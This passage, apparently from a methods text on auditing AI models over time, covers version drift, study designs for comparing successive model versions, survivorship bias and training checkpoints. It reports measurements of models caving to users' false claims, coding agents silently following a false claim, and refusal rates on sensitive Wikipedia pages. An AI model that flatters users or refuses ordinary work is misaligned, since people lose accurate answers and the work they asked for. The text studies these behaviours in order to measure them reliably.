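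According to documentation Facchini collected, the weights of Fable 5 stayed the same when Anthropic added its new filter. An outsider could have found some support for this by comparing how the model's answers changed across subjects. A filter should mainly affect the dangerous requests it targets, while retraining tends to change answers more widely. If refusals had risen sharply on those requests and tests of whole distributions of answers had found no change elsewhere, a filter would have been the better explanation. This wouldn't be conclusive, since careful retraining can also have a narrow effect.

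Outsiders could have worked out the most in the Gemini case, because the replacement was also available under its own name. A tester could have sent the same prompts to gemini-3.7-flash and gemini-3.8-flash on the same day. If the two sets of answers closely matched each other but differed from September's gemini-3.7-flash answers, a redirect would have been very likely. Answers alone usually can't distinguish version drift from a replacement, but they sometimes can when the tester suspects a specific replacement and can run it.

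The size of a difference is a poor guide to its cause. Facchini's elite-university effect was 0.41 for gemini-3.7-flash in September and 0.61 for gemini-3.8-flash in October. Claude Fable 5.1's effect rose almost as much in the same five weeks, with no announced replacement of the model. A reader could not tell from the four effect sizes alone which pair came from two different models.

Provider explanations also need checking against an archive, which can show whether the behaviour changed on the date the provider gives and on the kinds of prompts the explanation predicts. If the behaviour changed a week before the announced update, something else must have contributed. Sometimes there is no adequate explanation to check. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general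 responded. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Wording the conclusion

A conclusion about the cause should be worded no more strongly than the evidence supports. Each statement in the table requires more evidence than the one above it.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The score differs." | Two scores |
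| "The answers to these prompts differ by more than chance." | Both sets of answers, a single grader and a measure of noise |
| "What this identifier returned has changed." | Identical prompts, settings and test software, comparable accounts, and enough waves to rule out daily variation |
| "The change is probably due to a new filter." | A dated announcement, or results that are much more likely with a filter than without one |
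| "This version caused it." | Both versions run side by side, with everything else the same |
| "This version has lost the ability." | Failures on many different prompts designed to bring out the ability |

It is reasonable to conclude from the 2023 ChatGPT study that the change of version caused the difference in behaviour, as long as "version" means everything OpenAI changed between the two snapshots. The study doesn't justify the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability. For a hosted model, the tester also has to trust the provider to serve both versions in the same way. A laboratory that holds both sets of weights can check this itself and change one component at a time.

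Kirgis and colleagues could say that a new snapshot behind the alias probably caused the reversal. Facchini's evidence supports the more cautious statement that the answers gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned to one set of prompts probably changed between September 2025 and September 2026, for an unknown reason.

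## Following behaviour across successive model versions

Facchini's series on a GPT-4.1 snapshot will end when OpenAI shuts the snapshot down, which it plans to do in January 2027. Finding out how AI investors treat founders in 2030 will require a series that continues across successive models. Such a series can show how each version differs from the one before or how a product has changed for its users, but these two questions need different study designs.

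### Three designs and what each can date

A tester can run every available version on the same day (a same-day panel), test each version when it comes out (a release series), or send the same questions to a live service every week, whichever model is behind it (a live series).

Suppose a provider releases model A in January, installs a filter in front of the whole service in August, and releases model B the following January. The filter raises the refusal rate from 2% to 8%. Without it, A and B would refuse equally often.

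| Design | Result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Release series | A refuses 2% at its release, B refuses 8% at its own | B is stricter than A, which is wrong |
| Same-day panel, after B's release | Both refuse 8% | The versions don't differ, which is right, but the August rise is invisible |
| Live series | 2% until August, 8% afterwards | Something changed in August, which is right, but the cause is unknown |

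A same-day panel, which tests every version on one day, is the best way to compare versions because the date, test software and graders are the same for all of them. It works best with open-weight models, since a hosted model may no longer have its original configuration. A release series, which tests each version when it comes out, covers models before they are retired and records how they behaved when people first used them, but the test and its graders have to stay consistent for years. A live series, which repeats the test on a hosted model, can date a change to within a week, but the tester needs the model names returned with the responses to link the change to a version.

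The most practical long series is probably a release series with an overlap. Whenever a new version comes out, the tester runs it alongside the previous one in the same week. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of version *i*, the differences between neighbours add up to the total change:

$$s_k - s_1 = (s_2 - s_1) + (s_3 - s_2) + \dots + (s_k - s_{k-1})$$

Errors accumulate when a tester adds up the differences between successive versions. If each difference has an independent standard error of 1 point, the total after nine version changes has a standard error of 3 points, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of differences. The tester can check the total by occasionally running the oldest available version alongside the newest.

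### ChatLog and the two steps of 2023

In *ChatLog*, an early live series that began on 5 March 2023, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day.

One of their measures was the share of words in ChatGPT's answer that also appeared in a human's answer to the same question. This share averaged 0.282 until 23 March, 0.297 from 24 March, and 0.246 from 28 June to early October. When the researchers split each of the last two periods in half, the averages for the two halves differed by at most 0.0005.

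Nearly all the change happened on two dates. The score rose before it fell, but a line drawn from the first average to the last would have suggested a slow decline. A new GPT-3.5 snapshot probably caused the June step. OpenAI had released it about two weeks earlier, and Tu and colleagues say the company usually took about that long to update the alias.

*ChatLog* also put a larger set of 38,730 questions to ChatGPT once a month. On a reading comprehension test, its score fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. The monthly results only place this fall between the two runs, but the daily series suggests that it happened on 24 March. Kaplan points out that neither *ChatLog* nor the other early studies of changing models reported how small a change they could have detected.

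### Live series on politics and social issues

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the first months of AI Watchman, the project that measured the rise in refusals on abortion in September 2025. AI Watchman asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and counts how often they refuse. The researchers saved a fixed revision of every page, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

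Metaxa and Engler describe AI Watchman as a weekly project, but in 2025 it ran weekly tests only on OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. It tested the language models every two weeks because each round took about ten days. AI Watchman could therefore date a change in a model only to within about two weeks.

Dai and colleagues only partly knew which model versions they were studying. They list the OpenAI models as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without snapshot dates, and they reached DeepSeek through an alias that pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the time. They used an archive to date an older version of the moderation endpoint, labelling it July 2024 because its results matched those recorded in an earlier study.

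Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. With about ten pages per topic, this means it refused about four more pages. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint received the same text and showed no rise, so the pages can't explain the difference. But the project sent each page only once per round, so chance could have contributed.

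To examine how chance affected the abortion results, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. When a model refuses a page only some of the time, a single request per round can easily miss the refusals or make the model's behaviour seem to change. The researchers still conclude that abortion refusals probably increased.

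GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation that GPT-5 refuses less. However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. GPT-5 refused far less often because of length, but there is little sign here that it refused sensitive pages less often. GPT-5 also more often altered or shortened a page without openly refusing, and the project doesn't count such answers as refusals. A long series of measurements should therefore record the type of refusal as well as the total.

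*Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, asking them 200 questions on 12 political topics each week. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases. The study's abstract names the providers but not the model identifiers, so it doesn't show which versions answered. If most of the drift happened in release weeks, as it did in *ChatLog*, it would be a difference between versions, and extending the trend into the next year would make little sense. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* found sudden steps in some answers and irregular variation in others, so anyone analysing a weekly series has to allow for both.

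*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a daily series from autumn 2026 in which chatbots with web search scored presidential actions. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini and three Claude set-ups had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On a single day, they differed from other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The scores therefore varied more between models than they did over 25 days. The paper lists routing, model updates and changing news as possible causes of the movement over time.

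### Running old and new versions side by side

The clearest same-day design uses models whose weights anyone can download. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They knew exactly which revision of the published files they were using for each model. Each model answered a fixed set of 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three prompt formats, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions.

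Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points in either direction from one generation to the next, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. To estimate how much of the change was noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores never changed, and got an average change of 2.2 points. They conclude that nobody should assume a score for one version applies to the next.

The four lines behind this average differed widely. By the published scores, Qwen changed by 11.3 points per generation and Mistral by 3.7. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

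The second and third "generations" of Yi are the 6-billion and 9-billion-weight versions of Yi-1.5. Their scores differ by an average of 8.9 points, slightly more than the average for all the lines. The two versions came out at the same time, so elapsed time can't explain the difference. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the models in each line differ in training data, size and other respects, and they don't attribute the changes to any of these.

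The study kept only the totals for each test, so it could not use the more sensitive paired comparison of individual answers, and readers cannot check whether Qwen's fall came from worse answers or from a new way of formatting them. But the models are frozen, and the study used settings that always pick the most likely token, so someone could rerun the tests and recover most of the missing detail. Four of the five tests were modified versions of standard benchmarks, and all the models were small, which limits how far the exact figures apply elsewhere.

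In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sends identical prompts to dozens of models. The tests that use only an API have a median cost of three cents per model. In one test, he asks 20 questions with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and compares the models' answers to a neutral wording with their answers to a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?").

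Adding "right?" to a question made the older models agree more often and the newest ones less often. The effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points across GPT models, from +7 to −32 across Claude models, and from +16 to −11 across Qwen models. Two models released during the study also fitted the trend, which is better evidence than a trend found only in results already collected. But the finding depends on the wording. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question.

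Another test has a user pressure the model, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Parikh knows which models he requested, but he tested the older hosted ones as their providers serve them now, so their results may differ from those at launch. He also notes that older and newer models differ in size, price tier and training. The results are therefore good evidence that the older and newer models in his panel behave differently, but they don't show which change in development caused this.

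The surrounding software can affect these comparisons too, as it did in METR's tests. Parikh tested whether coding agents would silently follow a user's false claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's coding tool and in all six in another tool, OpenCode.

### Succession mixed with elapsed time

Facchini ran into the main problem with a broken release series in his second study, when he compared the four models he had tested in September 2025 with the successors their providers offered a year later. The gap in the table is how much more money founders from elite universities received, averaged over all founders, including those who got nothing.

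| Provider | Gap, old model | Gap, successor | Cohen's *d*, old and new | Same day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37, 0.34 | Yes |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42, 0.41 | No |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24, 0.77 | No |
| Mistral AI | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23, 0.51 | No |

Retirements had left Facchini only the OpenAI pair to test on the same day. If *A* is the old model, *B* its successor, and 0 and 1 the two dates, a comparison across the year has two parts:

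$$B_1 - A_0 = (B_1 - A_1) + (A_1 - A_0)$$

The first bracket is the effect of succession, and the second is the change under the old name. Facchini can calculate both for OpenAI, because he also tested GPT-4.1 in 2025, when the gap was €16,950:

$$24{,}987 - 16{,}950 = 12{,}021 + (-3{,}984) = 8{,}037$$

If OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.1, he would have seen a rise of about €8,000 and missed that the successor's gap was €12,000 larger than the old model's on the same day. For the other three providers, he has only the total on the left.

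Whether a gap grows or shrinks between versions can also depend on the scale. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in Cohen's *d*, because the successor's amounts varied more. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its *d* more than doubled because the standard deviation of its amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. A long series should therefore report both the raw difference and the spread.

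The preference took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. Among founders who received funding, the elite advantage fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the advantage in the chance of being funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

When Facchini tested all nine founder effects together, the successor differed from the old model in every pair. For the elite-university effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after strict correction for multiple testing. OpenAI's pair was the one clean comparison, but its increase had a corrected *p* of 0.60, so it doesn't establish that replacing the model changed this effect.

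### Gaps and survivors

When a model is retired before its successor arrives, or before the tester can run both, the series has a gap that an archive can partly fill. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 with the same conversations from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the user's first attempt to press it. When pressed a second time, it took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. These patterns could still be compared with Grok 4.3's, but Grok 3 could no longer be queried.

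A tester should show a gap like this as a break in the line, with the last date of the old model and the first date of the new one. The line shouldn't continue across the gap, because nothing shows when the change happened or whether it was gradual.

Leaving retired models out altogether can be worse. Suppose five models from 2025 gave in to pressure 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time, an average of 37%, and providers withdrew the last two because users complained. A panel run in 2027 would include only the other three, which average 25%. If the 2027 models average 25% too, the panel would show no progress, although the average across all models had fallen by 12 points.

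The bias can go the other way. Providers may keep a model because customers like how readily it agrees, and withdraw a firmer one that costs more to run. Old open-weight models also remain available long after most hosted models of the same age have been withdrawn, so the early part of a panel may contain a larger share of open-weight models than the later part. This could affect Parikh's oldest group, which is limited to models he could still access in 2026.

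In Facchini's case, a study limited to the surviving model would have included GPT-4.1, whose elite-university gap had shrunk, but missed DeepSeek's line, where the gap more than doubled. Testers should keep the results of retired models in the series and record why each model was retired. It also helps to calculate the trend with and without those results, since a large difference suggests survivorship bias.

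### Can a trait belong to a whole class of models?

In all 16 of Facchini's runs, which covered five providers and thirteen months, founders from elite universities received more money. The effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. He concludes that the whole class of models shares this preference, probably because their training data reflect how human investors have behaved, but that each measured size applies only to one model on one date. On this view, the preference persists when a provider replaces a model, but the old measurement of its size no longer applies.

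Some independent evidence suggests that models from different companies share traits. When Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, 27 chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On average, newer models' answers were closer in meaning to those of other companies' models. GPT-2, from 2019, is the oldest and most unusual of the models, so it probably accounts for part of the trend.

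Facchini's 16 runs are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only ten different models, because he tested some of them two or three times. If a share *q* of all such models lacked the trait, the chance of finding it in all ten would be

$$(1-q)^{10}$$

This falls below 5% only when *q* is above about 26%. Even if the ten were a random sample, the results would be compatible with a quarter of similar models showing no preference for elite founders. Models from one provider are also likely to resemble each other, which makes the effective sample smaller.

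Facchini also chose this preference for elite founders as his case study partly because it was large and present in all the models. He formed this hypothesis, too, after the first two waves. His third study is a fairer test because he specified the expected direction before collecting the data. Six models judged six different startup pitches, and the preference held in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed practically no preference when the startup worked on climate technology (*d* = −0.01). The size of the effect varied between pitches in every model.

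A trait that all models share can still change. Parikh's "right?" effect reversed in the GPT, Claude and Qwen lines, so an auditor who called it a lasting property of language models in 2023 would have been wrong by 2026. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) also reports that political biases both persisted and changed across updates to GPT.

The idea of a class-wide trait is most useful for deciding what to test. Given Facchini's results, it would be sensible to check any new model for a preference for elite founders, both in who gets funded and in how much they receive. The results aren't enough to assume that the next model has this preference or to estimate its size reliably. Facchini suggests auditing successive models as a class, but each new model would still need its own measurement before anyone could quote a figure for it.

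### Dating a behaviour within training

Successive releases are often months apart and differ in many ways. Training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save partway through training, allow much closer comparisons. Each checkpoint is a frozen state of the same model at a different stage of its development, so a tester can run the same test on all of them and find the stage at which a behaviour appears.

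In 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models, which let outsiders follow behaviour across successive versions of a model. There are 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and 154 checkpoints for each. EleutherAI also published the training text and the order in which it was used. These models are now far behind the best systems, but the design is still useful.

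The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models, covering both the initial training on large amounts of text and the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. One of these later stages, preference training, rewards the answers that people or other models prefer. Suppose a finished OLMo model agrees too readily with its users. If the checkpoint after preference training does this and the one before it doesn't, the behaviour appeared during that stage.

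This still doesn't identify the data responsible. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and each step covers about 2 million tokens, so about 2 billion tokens separate one checkpoint from the next. The crucial text could also have come earlier. A model may need to learn one thing before a later example has any effect, and a behaviour can build up gradually before it is strong enough to change an answer. Token probabilities can show some of this build-up before the answers change.

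How much a model's behaviour shifts during a training stage depends on the training method as well as the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models' stances shifted during preference training. When the training favoured opposing answers on climate change, the share of supportive answers fell by 41 percentage points with one method (PPO), 25 with another (DPO) and 17 with a third (SimPO).

To show that particular data caused a behaviour, researchers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, remove or replace the suspected text, and train again from there. They also need to repeat the training with the original text, because a second run might not show the behaviour even if nothing has changed. If, over several runs, the behaviour appears with the original text but not with the altered text, the original text was probably necessary for it.

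The Pythia team used saved checkpoints to test how pronouns in the training text affect gender bias. They resumed training from those checkpoints after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests, which is evidence that the pronouns in that part of the text affected the bias. The original checkpoints alone could not have shown this.
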